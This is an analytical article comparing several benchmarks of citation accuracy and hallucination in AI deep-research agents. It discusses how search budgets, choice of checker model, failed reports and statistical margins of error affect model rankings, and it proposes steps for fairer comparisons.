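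| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Page on topic | Fact check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
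| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 39–77% passed the fact check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence.

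The order of the models is less certain. The paper does not name the checking model or give its error rates, and reports only that people reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts. The number of questions is also unclear. Every success rate in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which fits 30, 60, 90 or 120 questions per model, but not 130. If the number was 30, Pixtral Large's score comes from five reports.

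### Does more searching cause more errors?

The researchers also tested two of the models with seven different limits on the number of tool calls. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed the fact check. At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and led to a page on the right topic.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
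| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. They argue that a model that has read many pages is more likely to mix up facts or attribute them to the wrong source. That could well be part of the explanation, but other things probably changed along with the amount of reading.

The comparison depends partly on the number of claims, which the paper does not give for each budget. If the percentages are simple shares of all the claims checked, they imply a minimum number. GPT-5.4's scores need at least 14 claims at two calls (11 supported) and at least 98 at ten calls (45 supported). If those are the true counts, the larger budget raised the number of supported claims from 11 to 45 and the number of unsupported claims from 3 to 53. The extra claims may also have been harder, since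 a model that has read only a page or two can do little more than repeat what it read. Claude Opus 4.6's 80.0% at two calls could be as few as four claims out of five, in which case its decline would mean very little.

The scoring also penalizes sentences that combine sources, because the checker compares a sentence with one cited page at a time. A model that has read more pages will probably write more of these sentences. The fact check would also have missed evidence further down long pages if it had the same 5,000-character limit as the topic check. The paper doesn't make clear whether it did, but cutting off text can inflate the unsupported rate severalfold.

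*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures found in the step-by-step logs of research agents. In "goal drifting", accumulated material distracts the agent from the original request, which fits the overload explanation. In "synthesis hallucination", the agent has no evidence for something the report is supposed to include and fills the gap from memory. A bigger search budget may encourage a more ambitious report with more of these gaps, and hallucinations would then come from having too little evidence for each claim.

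Researchers could separate these explanations by taking the pages from a two-call run, adding more pages on the same topic, and asking for the same number of claims each time. If support still fell, overload would be the likely cause. GPT-5.4's 62-point fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but nobody has yet shown what caused it.

### Why three benchmarks give three ranges

Two other evaluations give quite different scores for citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four deep research products and 12 models with search on 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model extracted each statement with the page it cites, merged duplicates, and judged whether the page gave enough evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy was 78–90% for the deep research products. For the other models, it ranged from 39% for one of Perplexity's models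 to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from requests people had made to Perplexity's deep research system. Specialists wrote about 39 criteria for each task, about five of them on citations, and weighted each one. A report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, minus deductions for faults, divided by the total weight of all positive criteria. Scores for citation quality ranged from 42% to 65%.

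| | Du and colleagues | Onweller and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Mid-2025 to early 2026 |
| Questions | Written by specialists | Partly from DeepResearch Bench | Adapted from users' requests |
| Unit scored | Distinct statement and its source | Sentence and its source | Specialist's criterion |
| Checker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not named | Gemini 3 Pro |
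| Range of scores | 39–94% | 24–77% | 42–65% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94% in the first column, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% in the second. But the second study used a different checker, kept duplicate statements, and applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it. Readers therefore can't tell from the two papers how much of the 40-point gap, if any, comes from the newer model being worse at citing.

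Most of the citation criteria behind the third column reward a report for citing primary sources, so a score of 65% does not mean that 35% of the citations lack support. A report could describe a drug regulator's decision accurately, cite a news article that fully supports the description, and still lose points for not citing the decision itself.

### One model with and without search

A better way to see the effect of search is to test the same model with and without it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) did this for two models in *HALLUHARD*, using questions on research papers, medical guidelines, law and programming. They told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. After the first answer, another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions.

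A checker built on GPT-5-mini then looked up the cited sources and read their full text where it could. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source did not exist as cited or did not fully support it. In programming, where answers seldom have citations, the whole response counted as hallucinated if it used software or functions that do not exist. The table gives the hallucination rates as percentages.

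| | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

GPT-5.2 had the lower average hallucination rate without search and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lower one with it, so a ranking from one setting would be wrong in the other. Search made a large difference for research papers and medical guidelines, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law, and so did Claude in programming.

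For research papers, Fan, Delsad and colleagues separated bad references from unsupported content. Search cut bad references to about 7% of claims for both models. Unsupported content fell from 84% to 30% for Claude, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. They suspect that the choice of sources explains some of this gap. Claude cited encyclopaedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from a link. GPT-5.2's higher rate may therefore partly result from its use of sources that a scientist would prefer.

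The models did not all get the same questions, because each follow-up depended on the model's previous answer. The checker's agreement with human annotators was 97% for references and 88% for content, but this test covered only about 120 claims from ten answers, all about research papers.

### The system around the model

Two products can use the same model but differ in how they search and what they pass to it. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's search and code tools and also inside Perplexity's deep research system. Its overall score was 46.7% with Anthropic's tools and 67.2% in Perplexity's system, and its citation scores were 42% and 63%, respectively. Upgrading to Claude Opus 4.6 added 13 points to the overall score with Anthropic's tools but only about three in Perplexity's system, so the benefit of a newer model can depend heavily on the system around it.

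Some of the difference between systems may come from how much they read. Perplexity's system read nearly 780,000 tokens per task with Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI's o3 system read about 45,000. But Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's tools read almost 670,000 tokens and still scored lower than the o3 system, so reading more does not guarantee a better report.

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they replaced a model's search tool. Their benchmark turns linked Wikipedia articles into a tree of facts and measures how much of the tree a report covers. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% with a search tool the researchers supplied. But the supplied tool searches a saved copy of Wikipedia, which is also the source of the facts in the tree, so the gain would probably be smaller if those facts came from elsewhere.

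### Number of citations and failed reports

A system that rarely cites anything can score very well or very badly, depending on the formula. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines citation integrity as the harmonic mean, as in F1, of the share of checkable claims that have a citation and the share of cited claims that their sources support.

A report that cites sources for 5% of its claims, all of them correctly, scores about 10%, but it would score 100% if an evaluator checked only the cited claims.

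Three open deep research systems ranked differently depending on what was measured. On citation integrity, LangChain's system scored 16%, Smolagents 5% and Tongyi 1%. Smolagents and Tongyi scored low mainly because they seldom cited anything. LangChain's system cited more often, although many of its sources did not support the claims. On a separate measure of whether claims are true, LangChain's system came last with 45%, behind Smolagents (58%) and Tongyi (55%).

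Onweller and colleagues suggest that models trade accuracy for quantity, since OpenAI's models wrote the most citations and most of Anthropic's were more accurate. This does not fit well with the tests by Du and colleagues, in which Google's deep research system had more supported citations per task than OpenAI's (111 versus 41) and slightly higher accuracy (81% versus 78%). Each comparison also includes so few companies that any other difference between them could produce the same pattern.

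Failed reports can also distort a ranking. Most studies calculate the rate only from the reports that a model completes, which may leave out the hardest questions. Pixtral Large passed the PwC fact check slightly more often than GPT-5.4 (51% against 48%), but it produced a cited report for only one question in six. If each failed report counts as zero in the average, Pixtral Large drops to about 9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from 69% to 57%, just below GPT-5.2, which it had led by ten points. Scoring failures as zero penalizes a model even when it declines for good reason, so studies should report the number of failures separately so that readers can calculate the rate both ways.

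### Topics

The mix of topics affects some systems' scores more than others. OpenAI's o3 system scored 52% across all of DRACO's tasks, compared with 59% for Google's system and 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 with search. On the academic tasks, all three scored 72–74%. The academic score is more useful for choosing a model to write scientific reports, although it comes from far fewer tasks.

Rao and colleagues found that the share of dead links varied widely between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. Across all subjects, its rate was 9.4% and GPT-5.1's was 8.5%, but in healthcare the gap was about ten points. Adding more healthcare questions to the test would therefore make Claude look worse without any change in either model.

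### Does a checker favour its own family?

The choice of checker can change the rate from 3% to 18% for similar answers. A checker that is more lenient with some models than with others is a more serious problem for comparing models. Evaluators worry especially that a checker will favour text from its own family of models.

Zhong and colleagues graded the same reports with three different checkers. The table shows some of the overall scores.

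| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Google | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

When the checker changed from Gemini to Claude, the two Claude models gained 10 and 12 points, while Google's system gained two and OpenAI's lost three. Claude Opus 4.5 went from five points behind OpenAI's system to nine points ahead. The Claude checker may have scored the two Claude models higher because of something about their reports' format, rather than because they were Claude models. Perplexity's system also used a Claude model but gained only five points, and GPT-5.2 did not obviously favour OpenAI's system.

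Rankings were more stable in other tests. The four highest-scoring systems in DRACO kept the same order with all three checkers. When Ben Avraham and colleagues replaced their Claude checker with DeepSeek and then Kimi, the scores changed but the order of their three systems hardly did.

The model that writes the questions can also affect the result. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and marking lists for *DRBench Pro*, and Claude Opus 5 came first with 57% coverage, ahead of Grok 4.5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%). Huang, Yan and colleagues then had Kimi K2.6 write a second version of the questions and marking lists for ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok on those cases shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to show how much of the original lead came from the choice of question-writing model.

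### Pages that change or do not open

Comparisons that use live web pages are hard to repeat because a page may change between one model's run and the next, and a later run may find newer facts. Ben Avraham and colleagues found that, for 20 questions on fast-moving subjects, reports written with current information covered 79% of the key facts, while those written with information from about a year earlier covered only 45%. Two equally good models tested months apart could therefore have very different coverage on such questions.

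Some web pages open normally in a browser but block automatic checks. In the larger test by Rao and colleagues, this happened with between 7% and 17% of each model's links, mostly those to academic publishers' sites. The researchers did not count these links as dead, and nearly all of them worked in an audit with a real browser. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link, which penalises a model for citing journals.

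How a study treats links to a single website can reverse a ranking. About 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automatic checks. Rao and colleagues counted these links as working because the ones they opened by hand did work. Counting them as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's rate from 8.5% to 26.7%, moving it from slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to far worse. Fan, Delsad and colleagues had to leave Gemini with search out of their comparison because their checker could not open Gemini's links.

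### How wide is the margin of error?

Even under identical conditions, two models can get different rates by chance. Many studies underestimate this chance variation because they treat every claim as independent, when claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together. If a model misreads one trial, for example, every sentence that relies on the misreading may be wrong.

Suppose a model writes 20 reports of 40 claims, and 20% of the 800 claims are unsupported. If the claims are independent, the 95% margin of error is

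1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 800) = 0.028, or ±2.8 percentage points

Let ρ be the correlation between claims in the same report, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they all share the same verdict. With *k* claims per report, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the margin grows by a factor of √4.9, or about 2.2, to ±6.1 points. The 800 claims then carry as much information as about 163 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 means that the underlying rates of individual reports have a standard deviation of about 13 points, which is quite plausible when some questions are much harder than others.

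Checking more claims in the same reports does little to narrow the margin of error. With 20 reports and a ρ of 0.1, the margin cannot fall below ±5.5 points, however long the reports are. Spreading the same 800 claims over 80 reports, ten from each, would reduce it to ±3.8 points.

This affects how much of the PwC ranking to believe. Suppose each model wrote 30 reports of 40 claims, half of the claims passed, and ρ was 0.1. The margin of error would be about ±6 points for each score and ±9 for the gap between two models. Seven of the 14 models scored between 45% and 54%, so the test could not reliably separate them. The 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini is far too large to be due to chance.

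Published margins often leave out this source of error. Rao and colleagues report that 8.47% of GPT-5.1's links were dead (interval 8.28% to 8.66%). That interval is correct only if all 83,736 links are independent, but the model gave about 46 links per answer, and links in the same answer may be correlated. If that correlation, ρ, were 0.1, the margin would be ±0.44 percentage points instead of ±0.19.

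Zhong and colleagues report most DRACO scores to within a few tenths of a point, but these margins reflect only how much a score changed when the checker graded the same reports five times. They don't measure how much scores would change on different tasks. If scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, having only 100 tasks would give a margin of about ±5 points.

### How to make a fair comparison

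A study that aims to compare the models themselves should do the following:

1. Give every model the same questions, and report how many it failed or declined to answer.
2. Give every model the same saved collection of sources, the same search tool and the same budget.
3. Name the checker and its prompt, and test it on human-labelled claims from every model in the comparison, since it may make more mistakes with some than with others.
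4. Compare the models question by question.
5. Report coverage beside the unsupported rate, so that a model cannot win by writing only a few safe claims.

The fourth step reduces the margin of error at no extra cost. For each of *m* questions, subtract one model's unsupported rate from the other's. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the margin on the average difference is approximately

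1.96 × *s* / √*m*

In the example with 20 reports, the rates of individual reports have a standard deviation of 14 points. If the two models answered different questions, the margin of error on the gap between their rates would be ±8.7 points. If they answered the same questions and their rates were correlated at 0.5, because the same questions were hard for both, the margin would be ±6.1 points. At a correlation of 0.8, it would be ±3.9 points. With only 20 questions, all of these margins should be slightly wider.

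*DRBench Pro* shows that the second step is practical. Huang, Yan and colleagues gave seven models the same copy of Wikipedia, the same tools for searching and opening pages, and the same budget. Coverage ranged from 32% for Gemma 4 31B to 48% for Qwen3.8 Max. Since the search setup was identical, these differences come from how the models planned, chose evidence and wrote, apart from chance and any bias in the marking. To measure hallucination as well, the researchers would have to check the claims in the same reports against the saved pages. A saved collection of full papers would suit scientific reports better than Wikipedia.

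Researchers can also compare only the writing by giving each model the same notes, as in the experiment that replaced only the report writer.

With these controls, the result no longer describes the products people use. A user gets a model with its own search tool, and a system with excellent search should receive credit for it. Qwen3.8 Max ranked first of the seven models tested with the shared tool, but last of the six tested with their own search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly tied, at 69.6% and 69.0%, when they answered from documents supplied to them. When they could search the web, Gemini led by 83.8% to 77.7%, though on a different set of questions. Tests on a saved collection also can't measure whether a system finds this month's papers.

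Someone choosing a product therefore needs a second test, in which each complete system answers the same questions in the same week and evaluators save every page the systems cite. If one system does better on this test but the two perform equally well on the shared sources, its advantage probably comes from its search, and the other system could catch up without a better model.
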